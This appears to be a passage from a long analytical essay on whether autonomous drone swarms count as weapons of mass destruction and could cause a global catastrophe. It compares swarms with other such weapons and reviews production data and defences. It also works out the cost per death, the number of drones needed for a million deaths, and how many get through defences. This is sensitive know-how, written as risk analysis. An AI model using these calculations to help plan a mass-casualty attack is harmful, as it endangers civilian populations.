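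Errors would not make this use much less likely. Jones notes that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and people of colour. That is a serious defect for an army trying to obey the law, but a government intent on killing a minority might accept the mistakes.

The two fears may also apply to different generations of drones. According to *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, Choussat expects that drones will eventually be able to tell people apart, but that versions without this ability will remain cheaper. Kallenborn's concern would then apply to the cheap drones and Aguirre's to the more capable ones, and armies could own both. If drones learned to spare civilians reliably, they would no longer belong to Kallenborn's class but would still belong to Aguirre's. Aguirre's answer seems better here, because a swarm that can recognise soldiers could still kill an entire army,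 and with different instructions it might use the same skill to find members of a minority.

It is less clear that selective weapons are more likely to be used for killing on a huge scale. Aguirre points out that the United States has shown little reluctance to carry out drone strikes in certain countries, and suggests that lower civilian losses could reduce that reluctance further. A commenter on his essay replied that history does not show people becoming much more willing to go to war as weapons become more precise, because states mainly consider their national interest. American drone strikes are small attacks, so they are weak evidence about whether a government would be more willing to kill 100,000 people if it could choose the victims. Still, governments that have committed genocide have often gone to great trouble to identify their victims, and a weapon that could identify them would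 remove some of that work.

### Objections to the label

One objection to calling a drone swarm a weapon of mass destruction is that almost any weapon can cause mass casualties if somebody buys enough of it. Jones's point about guns and soldiers answers this objection for rifles. It works less well for cruise missiles, which also need no pilot and can be launched in large salvos by a fairly small number of people. Few would call a stock of conventional cruise missiles a weapon of mass destruction. Such a stock differs from a swarm mostly in price, so Jones's reply succeeds only if autonomous drones are cheap enough to buy in enormous numbers.

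One objection to Kallenborn's definition is that an autonomous swarm with a single armed drone would meet it. He replies that people can also make chemical and biological weapons in trivial amounts, and he asks states to agree on a threshold based on the number of armed drones and their munitions. Kallenborn's *In Defense of ‘WMD’* uses 1,000 armed drones as a rule of thumb but calls for modelling to find a less arbitrary number. He admits that a state facing a limit of 1,000 might build a swarm of 999.

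Others object that politicians have abused the term. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials used it when accusing Iraq of hiding chemical and biological weapons. Critics say the term made these sound as dangerous as nuclear weapons, which nobody claimed Iraq had. Kallenborn responds with a 2012 Washington Post poll in which only 17% of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, but 63% said they would support it if Syria's government used chemical weapons on its people, and 70% if it lost control of those weapons. The pollsters asked about chemical weapons by name, so he concludes that the vague phrase was not what frightened people.

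The poll does not show this, because it did not ask a second group the same question with the words "weapons of mass destruction". After decades of hearing the two terms together, people may have carried the fear from one to the other. The poll does show how much support for a war can depend on the kind of weapon involved. The label would bring swarms under two treaties that ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and from space, and Viveros Álvarez hopes its stigma would deter states from using them. But the same stigma could help a government win support for attacking a country it accuses of building swarms.

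Another objection is that a swarm is a collection of small weapons, and nobody counts all the rifles in an army as one weapon. Viveros Álvarez answers that the drones in a swarm share information and act as one. This is true of real swarms, but her reply would not cover thousands of drones that each attacked independently, which could also kill many people. Aguirre's definition covers such drones, because one person could launch them all.

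The objection does matter for defence, because destroying half of a swarm may prevent about half of the deaths, while stopping one of two nuclear warheads may not save the city.

### Comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Kallenborn, in *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, likens swarms to chemical weapons, to biological weapons that are not contagious, and possibly to low-yield nuclear weapons. The main differences are these:

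| | Drone swarm | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Depends on how many drones get through | One weapon can kill hundreds of thousands | About 90,000 deaths in the First World War | Potentially very large, but unreliable |
| **Control** | Owner can set an area, but drones may err or stray | Blast is immediate, fallout drifts | Depends on wind and weather | Depends on weather, and on spread if contagious |
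| **Contagion** | None | None | None | Some agents |
| **Damage to property** | Relatively little | Very heavy | Little, but contamination can last for weeks | Little |
| **Barriers to acquisition** | Ordinary parts, but difficult integration and testing | Fissile material and a costly programme | Controlled materials, and hard to spread over a city | Controlled materials, and hard to use reliably |

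Contagion is the most important point of comparison for a global catastrophe. A contagious disease can cross borders and keep killing without further effort by the attacker. A drone kills only the people it reaches, so a swarm's death toll is roughly limited by how many drones its owner can build and deliver, unless the attack sets off something else, such as a famine or a wider war.

This limit also makes swarms easier to control, which may make them more attractive. Choussat argues that a contagious weapon threatens its own user and that chemical weapons are hard to spread over a whole city, whereas a swarm could besiege one city and stay there. That assumes the drones work as intended, and Kallenborn worries that a rogue swarm could cross into a neighbouring country and kill people there, possibly bringing that country into the war.

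An invader might also prefer a swarm because it would leave buildings and land largely intact. Aguirre considers this a major difference from other weapons of mass destruction, since the territory would soon be habitable again. Someone would have to clear the unexploded drones, but that is easier than waiting for fallout to decay.

Drones are easier to acquire than nuclear weapons because they need no fissile material. Kallenborn notes that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the Perdix swarm from commercial components. Choussat adds that drones have so many civilian and ordinary military uses that governments have found it hard to restrict them. But a student project is far from a tested weapon, and it is mainly small swarms that are easy to acquire. The sceptical commenter on Aguirre's essay reasonably pointed out that producing hundreds of thousands of killing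 machines would be a major industrial undertaking, beyond any terrorist group.

Drone swarms may not be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Aguirre estimated that drones able to kill 100,000 people could cost $40 million, including delivery. Maas and colleagues compared this with published estimates for nuclear weapons. An American B61 bomb costs about $4.9 million, a Minuteman III missile with three warheads about $48.5 million, and a North Korean warhead between $18 million and $53 million. A single modern warhead could kill more than 100,000 people in a large city, so a state that already has nuclear weapons would gain little by buying a swarm for this purpose. These prices exclude the billions that a new nuclear programme costs, so a swarm might be much cheaper for a state without one.

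Maas and colleagues also quote a 1969 UN study, which put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological weapons. These figures are in the dollars of the time and describe the weapons and cities of the 1960s, and Maas and colleagues themselves call them outdated. They conclude that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so, which is about as much as anyone can conclude from such poor data.

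### Mass destruction and global catastrophe

Even if a drone swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction, that is little evidence that it could cause a global catastrophe. In his 2021 article, Kallenborn says that a swarm could in theory do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which he describes as tens of thousands of deaths, but that most swarms would do far less. He calculates that matching the death toll in Nagasaki would take 39,000 armed drones, using a low estimate of that toll and assuming that every drone kills one person.

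Those two bombs are near the bottom of the range of nuclear yields. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021) lists the Hiroshima bomb at 15 kilotons and the largest American warhead then deployed at 1.2 megatons, 80 times as powerful. The Soviet Tsar Bomba had a yield of 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Deaths do not rise in proportion to yield, but Kallenborn himself doubts that swarms could match most major nuclear weapons.

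Maas and colleagues write that at least 140,000 people died in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki. The total is about a fifth of their threshold of one million deaths for a global catastrophe, and both cities were in one country. Kallenborn's range for Nagasaki is 39,000 to 80,000 deaths. To kill a million people across several regions of the world, swarms would have to match that toll between 13 and 26 times.

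## How many drones a global catastrophe would take, and what they would cost

Kallenborn's figure of 39,000 drones to match the death toll in Nagasaki is a minimum, because in a real attack many drones would never arrive, and others would miss. Two short formulas allow for this:

drones needed = deaths ÷ f

total cost = drones needed × unit price × m

The cost per death is the unit price times m, divided by f, where f is the share of all drones built that cause a death and m is a multiplier for delivery and support. If m is 2, moving and launching the drones costs as much as buying them.

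The share f has to account for everything that can go wrong after a drone leaves the factory. Some drones break in storage, some crash, defenders shoot some down, and some attack a person whom another drone has already hit. A drone could also kill several people, which would raise f. But as Maas and colleagues point out, each drone would then need more munitions, and munitions would become the bottleneck.

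### Three estimates

Turchin assumes that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, roughly the cost of a major American submarine programme. Divided among ten billion people, a little more than the world's present population, that allows $10 for each drone. The calculation assumes that f is 1 and that delivery is free. In 2018 the cheapest small drones with cameras cost about $30, which would have brought the total to $300 billion, an amount he considered unaffordable even for a superpower.

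He also suggests that drones might reach a price of $1 if electronics and manufacturing keep getting cheaper, though he doesn't derive this figure from the budget. By his formula, $100 billion would then buy ten drones for every person, so nine out of ten could fail. If delivery doubled the cost, four out of five could still fail. At $10 each, the same budget buys one drone per person, so extinction is affordable only if every drone works and there are no added costs.

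In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre supposes that factories could mass-produce small lethal drones for $100 each, that half of them would each kill one person, and that delivery would double the cost. At the resulting $400 per death, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million, which is within reach of many governments and some very rich individuals.

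His figures are optimistic for the attacker. If each drone instead cost $500, only one in 20 caused a death, and delivery again doubled the cost, each death would cost $20,000, and a million deaths would take 20 million drones and $20 billion.

| | $10 drone | $100 drone | $500 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share that cause a death (f)** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **Multiplier for delivery (m)** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
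| **Cost per death** | $10 | $400 | $20,000 |
| **Drones for a million deaths** | 1 million | 2 million | 20 million |
| **Cost of a million deaths** | $10 million | $400 million | $20 billion |
| **Cost of ten billion deaths** | $100 billion | $4 trillion | $200 trillion |

Even in the harsher case, killing a million people would cost only a fifth of the budget Turchin assumes for a superpower. Killing everyone would cost about two years of the world's economic output, even assuming, unrealistically, that the last survivors were as easy to find as the first victims.

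### Which assumption matters most

The harsher case costs 50 times as much per death as Aguirre's. Raising the price from $100 to $500 multiplies the cost per death by five, and lowering f from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies it by another ten.

In the formula, halving f has the same effect on cost as doubling the price. But f is the more important unknown, partly because drone prices are roughly known, while nobody has measured what share of a very large autonomous attack would succeed. If f is lower, the attacker must also build, store and move more drones, whereas a higher price only means spending more money.

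A few assumptions are enough to give a low value of f. Suppose about 17% of drones would succeed without any defences, as in the earlier five-step example. If defenders stopped 70% of the drones on the way, f would be about 0.05. If most people then stayed indoors, where the drones could not reach them, f might fall to 0.005. A million deaths would then take 200 million drones, which would cost $200 billion, twice Turchin's limit. f would probably also fall during an attack, because later drones would no longer find people in the open.

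The US military's recent trials show how quickly one part of f can change. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that only 24% of the drones in the first competition flew 10 kilometres. In the second, a few months later, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the first counts drones and the second counts models, and companies had every reason to prepare their entries carefully. Still, a drone has to reach its target to kill anyone, so an improvement like this would reduce the number of drones needed.

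The multiplier for delivery is also very uncertain. A factor of two may be reasonable for an army already close to its targets. Turchin thought small battery-powered drones would need large carriers that cost more than the drones themselves, which implies a multiplier above two. If it were ten, killing a million people in the harsher case would cost $100 billion.

### The production objection and current output

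Maas and colleagues doubted in 2023 that states could obtain enough drones for a global catastrophe, because the military market was small. They cited a 2019 estimate by the defence publisher Jane's that buyers worldwide would purchase more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The consumer market was much larger, at around five million drones in 2020, with a forecast of 9.6 million for 2030. They concluded that an attack on the scale of a global catastrophe might become possible if all commercial supply chains switched to weapons.

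They also noted that they could be wrong if states preparing to fight a strong opponent, rather than insurgents, came to see drones as decisive and raised production quickly. In 2020, the US Navy was already discussing attacks by "super swarms" of up to a million drones.

In January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia was making 404 Shahed-type drones a day, according to LIGA.net's *Russia plans to increase production to use up to 1000 drones* (2026). At that rate, Russia makes more attack drones in five days than Jane's expected the whole world to buy in ten years.

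Output of smaller drones is much higher, though the counts vary widely. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine makes ten million drones a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Ukraine's security council has put the country's capacity at more than eight million FPV drones a year, spread over more than 160 companies (LIGA.net, 2026, *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year*). Independent analysts give lower figures, estimating that Ukraine built about four million flying and naval drones in 2025 and is on course for five or six million in 2026 (TechRadar, *'More than any other country in the world'*).

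Ukrainian officials are asking allies to pay for more production, so they have a reason to quote capacity instead of output. Some headlines are also misleading. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is based on a ministry statement that deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025. That is an increase of about 270% in deliveries, not production, and the agency may be buying a larger share of the country's drones.

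Estimates for Russia differ even more. Syrskyi, citing Ukrainian military intelligence, says Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones* (2026). The Week's *A killer robot revolution* puts Russian output at more than six million drones a year. But TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* gives 1.2 to 1.8 million, also from Ukrainian intelligence. The lower figure may refer to an earlier year or a different set of drones.

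Ukraine and Russia together make about six million drones a year by the low estimates and about 17 million by the high ones. At those rates, they would take between 14 months and a little over three years to make the 20 million drones needed to kill a million people in the harsher case, where 19 out of 20 drones fail. The number of drones needed is therefore no longer enough on its own to rule out a million deaths.

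Nearly all of these drones still need a pilot, however, and many only scout or carry supplies. Their prices are also a poor guide to the price of an autonomous weapon. The Week reports that small drones can cost as little as a few hundred dollars, so $500 is a reasonable price for a cheap piloted drone. But a drone that finds people by itself needs more computing power and probably better sensors. Six years after Aguirre suggested $100, no army is known to be buying armed autonomous drones at that price.

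The United States pays much more. Its $1 billion Drone Dominance Program, which began in late 2025, buys small attack drones through a series of competitions, and the Pentagon hopes to cut the price from $5,000 to about $3,000 per drone. It had ordered 30,000 by this summer, planned to order 60,000 more in September, and wants over 200,000 by 2027. In the latest round it ordered 14,000 from the Californian company Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026).

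The American programme would supply only 1% of the drones needed in the harsher case. At $3,000 each, with the other assumptions unchanged, killing a million people would cost $120 billion instead of $20 billion. These drones are not equivalent to the cheapest Ukrainian ones. Neros, for example, says its model can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected. But the comparison shows how much a state's choice of suppliers and requirements can raise the cost.

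### Whether mass production could bring the price down to a dollar

Turchin expects drones to get cheaper as factories make more of them. He uses a standard cost model in which a thousandfold increase in production cuts the cost of each drone to a seventh. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the cost falls by about 18% each time production doubles (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 1/7).

He combines this with a forecast that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021. A thousand times that number is 67 billion. He assumes that the cheapest toy drones, which sold for $20, cost less than $10 in bulk, so a sevenfold reduction would bring them to about $1.30 each. The total would be roughly $100 billion, so he concludes that manufacturing advances could allow states to build tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s.

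The forecast he started from seems to have been far too high. Maas and colleagues report sales of around five million consumer drones in 2020, less than a tenth of the figure he used for the following year. Part of the gap may come from counting toys differently, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain all of it.

Making tens of billions of drones this decade now looks infeasible. If the world made 20 million military drones in 2026 and doubled its output every year, it would have made about 300 million by the end of 2029 (20 + 40 + 80 + 160), or 3% of ten billion. Turchin said only that advances could allow such numbers, not that any state would choose to build them. But even that would require the supply of factories, parts and trained workers to grow much faster than it has in Ukraine, where a long war has provided a very strong incentive.

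Turchin's rate of cost reduction looks more reasonable. The Drone Dominance Program originally planned to increase orders from 30,000 to 150,000 drones while the price fell from $5,000 to $2,300, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025). The price would have fallen by about 28% each time orders doubled. With the later target of $3,000, the fall is about 20%, close to Turchin's figure. These prices are targets rather than results, and the programme is also changing designs and suppliers, so they can't show how much of the saving would come from volume.

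Even if the rate is right, it would not bring the price of an armed drone close to $10. If a drone costs $500 when output is ten million a year, the price would have to fall by a factor of 50. At 18% per doubling, that takes about 20 doublings, and factories would then be making ten trillion drones a year, more than a thousand for every person alive. Turchin gets a much lower price because he starts from a toy drone, which is cheap partly because it can't fly far, recognise anybody or do any harm. Adding these abilities raises the price.

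Very cheap drones would therefore have to be a different kind of machine. Turchin expects drones to become smaller and to be made with printed parts in highly automated factories, and he notes that lighter drones need less material. Maas and colleagues reply that very small drones lack the power, range and computing capacity to do much more than reconnaissance. The smallest machine Turchin mentions is the insect-like RoboBee, which weighed less than a tenth of a gram. In 2018 it could not carry its own battery or a useful computer. Its successors may be able to, but the current mass production of FPV drones is not leading towards such machines.

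### What losses in Ukraine suggest about the success rate

The war in Ukraine is the only case where anyone can compare millions of small drones with the casualties they cause. The comparison is crude because Ukraine's government publishes most of the numbers and outsiders can't verify them.

In mid-July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian minister, said that drone strikes had helped kill or badly wound about 167,000 Russian soldiers since the start of the year, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones*. Ukraine made between 2.5 and 5 million drones in half a year, depending on whether we use the analysts' estimate or Zelensky's. That is about 15 to 30 drones made for each soldier killed or badly wounded.

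Not all of these soldiers died. If half of them did, Ukraine built 30 to 60 drones for each death, and f was about 0.017 to 0.033, which is somewhat worse for the attacker than the harsher case. At this rate, a million deaths would take 30 to 60 million drones. At $500 each, doubled to cover delivery, they would cost $30 billion to $60 billion. The half is a guess, and if only a quarter of the soldiers died, the number of drones and their cost would double.

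We can also count missions instead of drones. Syrskyi said Ukrainian drone units flew nearly 357,000 missions in April and struck more than 160,700 verified targets, according to Censor.NET. Zelensky said over 35,000 Russians were killed or badly wounded that month from all causes, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Сырский: РФ планирует изготовить более 7 млн FPV-дронов* (2026). Estimates of the share due to drones range from about 60% (the security council's figure for FPV drones alone) to 90% (the upper figure in The Week). That gives 11 to 17 missions for each Russian killed or badly wounded by drones.

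The number of missions differs from the number of drones because a scout or bomber drone can fly many times, while an FPV drone usually flies once. Many drones also crash in training, fail inspection or sit in a warehouse. Both methods give an answer in the tens, which makes the estimate slightly more credible, but they rely on overlapping official claims and could share the same errors.

These rates can't simply be applied to civilians. Several differences would make civilians easier to kill. Soldiers near the front expect drone attacks, so they dig in, spread out and use jammers. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that Russian assault groups once had dozens of people and now often have only a few. People in a city live close together and, at least on the first day, would not expect an attack. Ukraine also aims many of its drones at vehicles,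 guns and supply lines, while an attacker who cared only about the number of deaths would choose targets differently. In April, Ukraine's drones struck more than four targets for every serious casualty, even if we assume that drones caused all the casualties.

Other differences have the opposite effect. Skilled pilots fly most of Ukraine's drones and can recognise a hiding place or go around an obstacle, whereas an autonomous drone would have to do this alone. Soldiers must keep moving, fighting and collecting supplies within range of the enemy, often for months, so drones get many chances to find them, while civilians could stay inside for days once they understood the danger. Ukrainian crews also usually work within tens of kilometres of their targets, with workshops behind them and other drones scouting ahead.

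It isn't clear which group of differences is larger. A surprise attack on a crowded place could be far more lethal per drone than attacks at the front, but an attack on a million people in several regions could hardly stay a surprise, so its average success rate might be much lower than its rate in the first hours. Values of f from 0.005 to 0.2 all seem possible, so a million deaths could take between five million and 200 million drones.

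### What still limits an attacker

A state that wanted 20 million quadcopters would need 80 million motors, along with batteries, cameras and speed controllers. Roblin (2026) writes in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that Ukraine and Russia can build millions of drones because they buy cheap, mass-produced Chinese components. American law forbids the US military to use those components.

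The American programme, which does without them, is behind schedule. Companies were supposed to deliver all the drones from the first competition within four and a half months. After more than five months, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 listed on the programme's public tracker, or about 60%, and only three of the 11 companies had finished. Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of approved sensors, motors, batteries and chips. The Pentagon expected a shortage and placed the orders partly to persuade suppliers to build new factories, so it may not last. Ukraine's security council says that Ukrainian companies now make components at home, but does not say what share.

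China's own capacity is harder to assess. TechRadar gives a typical estimate of about two million drones a year, the vast majority of them civilian, while The Week says China is believed to make more than Russia's six million. China's output of parts may be a better measure than its output of finished drones. If Roblin is right about where Ukraine and Russia get their parts, Chinese factories already make enough motors and batteries for many millions of military drones a year, and China could presumably assemble more drones itself if its government wanted to.

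The production objection therefore still holds for most countries. A state without access to Chinese parts would probably struggle to build even one million drones quickly. China and any country it was willing to supply would not have this problem. China could also stop another state's build-up by cutting off exports, at least until that state developed its own suppliers.

An attacker would also have to stockpile the drones. Ukraine and Russia use many of their drones soon after receiving them, so high annual output does not mean that either has a large stockpile. Batteries lose capacity with age, and software and radios may stop working against newer defences. If a tenth of a 20-million-drone stockpile became useless each year, replacing those two million drones at $500 each would cost $1 billion a year, which a large state could afford. But the storage sites, maintenance crews and constant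 orders would be difficult to hide, and other countries would have time to respond.

Distance is the hardest obstacle to overcome. The drones in the American trials flew 15 kilometres, so an attacker would have to bring them close to their victims, and a global catastrophe requires deaths in several regions of the world. Turchin calculated that a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tons, which only large cargo ships could carry. Twenty million of them would weigh 2,000 tons, but armed drones in use today are much heavier than 100 grams. At two kilograms each, 20 million drones would weigh 40,000 tons.

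Drones that fly further cost more. The Week puts the price of a Shahed-136 at about $35,000, 70 times that of the $500 drone. Russia makes 404 a day, or about 147,000 a year. At that rate, 20 million would take more than 130 years to make, and they would cost about $700 billion. An attacker would need fewer than 20 million, since one large drone can kill several people. Turchin hoped that small fuel engines would give small, cheap drones a range of 1,000 kilometres, but the three-gram engine he found cost $345, more than 30 times his budget for the entire drone.

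Delivering drones is much cheaper for an army already fighting near a city, because it has roads, depots and crews within range. That makes a very large death toll in one country easier to imagine than the same toll spread over several continents.

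## Whether defences keep up

The number of drones needed to cause a catastrophe depends heavily on leakage, the share of attacking drones that get through a defence. If defenders shoot down 90% of 1,000 drones, leakage is 10% and 100 drones get through.

In the earlier five-step example, about 17% of drones would succeed if nobody tried to stop them. If each drone costs $500 and delivery doubles the cost, the cost of killing a million people rises steeply as leakage falls:

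| Leakage | Share of drones that cause a death | Drones needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0.17 | 6 million | $6 billion |
| **30%** | 0.05 | 20 million | $20 billion |
| **10%** | 0.017 | 59 million | $59 billion |
| **1%** | 0.0017 | 590 million | $590 billion |

If about 6% of the drones get through, the attack costs $100 billion, which Turchin took as the most a superpower would spend. Defences could therefore make such an attack unaffordable without being perfect, but they would have to stop about 94% of the drones, averaged over all the places under attack, including those with no defences.

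### What it costs to stop a drone

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one drone, divided by what that drone cost the attacker. Suppose an attacker launches 1,000 drones at $35,000 each, roughly the price of a Shahed-136, and the defender fires one $4 million missile at each. The attack costs $35 million and the defence costs $4 billion, so the ratio is about 114 to 1 if every missile hits. If only 90% hit, 100 drones get through and the defender has spent $4.4 million for each drone it stopped, which raises the ratio to 127 to 1.

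No country could keep firing a missile at every such drone for long. Russia reportedly makes 404 of these drones a day, and firing one missile at each would cost $1.6 billion a day, or about $590 billion a year. The defender would also need about 147,000 missiles a year, and would probably run out of missiles before it ran out of money.

The United States has faced a similar problem in the 2026 war with Iran. Choussat writes that it is spending millions of dollars over the Strait of Hormuz to intercept Shaheds that cost tens of thousands. If he means millions for each drone, an interception costs at least ten times as much as the drone and could cost several hundred times as much.

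Interceptor drones, which ram an incoming drone or explode beside it, are much cheaper. They use many of the same parts as small attack drones, so we can assume they cost roughly the $3,000 that the Pentagon hopes to pay for a small attack drone. A thousand interceptors would then cost $3 million against an attack that cost $35 million, a ratio of about 0.09 to 1. Even if only one interceptor in 11 hit its target, the defender would spend slightly less to stop each drone than the attacker had spent to build it.

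This advantage disappears against smaller drones. A $3,000 interceptor costs six times as much as a $500 FPV drone, and a $4 million missile costs 8,000 times as much. Choussat notes that defenders usually reserve physical interception for expensive drones that fly fixed routes and use it against small ones only as a last resort.

Cheap interceptors can reduce leakage because the defender can afford more of them. If each hits 90% of the time, firing one at each of 1,000 drones would let an expected 100 through, whatever the interceptors' price. Firing two at each drone would cut that to ten, if the misses were independent, and would still cost only $6 million.

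Judging defences by this ratio ignores the value of what they protect. Spending $4 million to save a $100 million aircraft is worthwhile, even at 114 to 1. Suppose a government would also pay up to $10 million to save a life. If each drone would otherwise kill one person, even the missile is worth firing. If only one drone in 20 would kill one person, stopping a drone is worth $500,000 on average, which justifies the interceptor drone but not the missile.

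The cost-exchange ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether a defence is worth buying. It is more useful for judging how long each side can keep fighting, because an attacker with a much cheaper weapon may still be launching drones after the defender has run out of ammunition.

### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

Experts were arguing about defences before millions of drones reached the battlefield. In December 2017, Paul Scharre, who had helped to shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, responded to the film "Slaughterbots" in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, an article listed by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. He called the film effective propaganda but said it failed as an argument for a ban.

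Scharre accepted that the technology existed. As Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reports, he disputed four of the film's assumptions:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure. The American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or catch small drones, and he thought chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. He added in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019) that a growing threat gives people more reason to invest in countermeasures.

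Russell, Tegmark and others replied to his article in early 2018. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes their reply at length. They questioned whether anyone could quickly develop "cheap, effective, wide-area defenses" against tiny drones. Their example was the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had as strong a motive to defend itself as any country could have, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, which was worse than at the start.

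The Blitz shows that a strong incentive doesn't guarantee a quick solution, but it isn't typical even of British air defence in that war. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) note in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that historians widely credit radar with a decisive role in the Battle of Britain, fought mostly in daylight shortly before the Blitz. A country can also fail almost completely to intercept an attack without losing millions of people. The defenders shot down hardly any bombers during the Blitz, but it killed only a little over 40,000 civilians, or about one for each sortie. Many bombs missed, and many people took shelter.

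Scharre and his critics were partly answering different questions. He argued that countermeasures exist, while they doubted that these could protect a wide area cheaply and soon. Both claims can be true, because a countermeasure such as chicken wire over a window protects only one room.

Events since then support parts of both views. Scharre was right that people would invent many countermeasures and that the threat would drive investment. But he was too optimistic if he expected those countermeasures to contain small drones, which still cause most of the casualties in Ukraine despite years of intense work on stopping them. His critics' main fear remains untested, because nobody has yet attacked a city with a large number of small drones that choose their own victims. But the critics also doubted that anyone could quickly develop a cheap defence over a wide area, and no country has built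 one.

### How defences have changed

Choussat writes that 75% of some types of drones made today never reach their targets, but he doesn't say which types. That figure presumably includes drones that crash, lose their connection or fail in some other way, as well as those that defences stop. Even if defences caused all of these losses, 25% of the drones would get through, and by the same calculation as before, killing a million people would cost about $24 billion. Defences that good would help greatly, but a large state could still afford the attack.

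Radio jamming has been the most important anti-drone tool in Ukraine. The Economist's *Thankfully, the technology to combat rogue drones is getting better* describes a survey of anti-drone systems in which jamming was also the most common countermeasure, though effectiveness and reliability varied widely. Jamming is much less effective against drones that trail a fibre-optic cable or navigate on their own, so armies have had to add defences that physically stop or destroy them.

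Nets are the simplest of these defences. In 2023 Pavlo Tsybenko, then acting head of a drone academy near Kyiv, said that only a net could help against an FPV drone. In an interview that Schneier quotes in *The Future of Drone Warfare*, he predicted that countries all over Europe would soon have to hang nets above their cities, or at least above government buildings. Choussat now describes corridors of netting that run for miles over Ukrainian roads and even cover cities. Engineers keep trying other ideas. In *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026), Trench Art describes a Ukrainian prototype that uses spinning razor wire to cut the fibre-optic cables of Russian drones, but doubts that it is practical.

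Lasers have taken longer to deploy. A 2015 article in War on the Rocks reports that the US Navy had already shown in a test at sea that a laser could shoot down a drone. In 2025, the military blog Naval Gazing wrote that lasers had begun to reach the field but were still fairly expensive and not widely available. High-power microwave weapons, which disable a drone's electronics, were slightly further behind.

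The main defences differ greatly in what they can protect:

| Defence | What it can protect | Area covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radio jamming** | Vehicles, positions and buildings | Usually a short distance around each jammer | Low per use |
| **Missiles** | Bases and cities, mainly against larger drones | Up to tens of kilometres | As much as $4 million per shot |
| **Guns** | Ships, bases and single sites | A short distance | Cheap ammunition, but expensive guns and radars |
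| **Interceptor drones** | Bases, cities and parts of a front | Depends on their number and on sensors | Probably thousands of dollars each |
| **Nets and coverings** | Roads, entrances and streets | Only what they enclose | Low for each metre |
| **Lasers** | Ships, bases and important sites | Less than 10 kilometres | Pennies per shot, but expensive systems |
| **Microwaves** | Bases and important sites | A limited area around each weapon | Low per shot, but expensive systems |
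| **Shelter** | Most people, for a limited time | Wherever there are solid buildings | Little money, but normal life stops |

Some of these defences are hard to use near civilians. The Economist points out that a rifle bullet can kill somebody several kilometres away, so shooting at a stray drone near an airport may be more dangerous than the drone. A government under mass attack would probably accept that risk, but the risk makes it harder to install guns throughout a city in peacetime or to train with them there.

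### Bases, front lines and populations

A military base is small, and its commander knows exactly what needs protection, but a few drones can do enormous damage there. If 100 drones out of 1,000 reach an airfield, they might destroy dozens of parked aircraft, whereas the same 100 drones might kill fewer than 100 people in a city. A base's defences therefore need to stop nearly every drone, but only over a few square kilometres.

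Many bases don't have that protection yet. According to a passage discussed by Schneier's readers in *The Ramifications of Ukraine’s Drone Attack*, militaries had relied on electrified fences and guard posts before Ukraine's "Spider web" attack on Russian airfields, and would now have to defend against cheap drones as well. But the number of important bases is limited, and a rich country could afford to put several kinds of defence around each.

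A front line is much longer, but an army can accept that some drones will get through. Its soldiers can disperse and dig in, it expects losses, and its defences work well enough if supplies and replacements keep arriving. By that standard, both armies in Ukraine have kept up with drones, though a terrible number of people have died.

The risk of a global catastrophe depends mainly on whether defences can protect whole populations, which are the hardest target to defend. A single weapon that gets through matters less than it would at an airfield, but the defences would have to cover almost everywhere, because people live almost everywhere. Turchin argues that very good protection is possible only for a small group and for a short time. He expects that in a global attack a few thousand people would have it and billions would have none.

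Cities are expensive to cover with lasers because buildings block the line of sight. A laser with a range of 10 kilometres could cover about 310 square kilometres of open ground, so four might be enough for a city of 1,000 square kilometres. If buildings cut the useful range to one kilometre, the city would need about 320. At an assumed $10 million each, they would cost $3.2 billion. Choussat's core argument is that defences can work locally but will struggle to cover a busy residential area, where people are exposed and defenders rarely have a clear view. Defenders would also have to install the systems before an attack.

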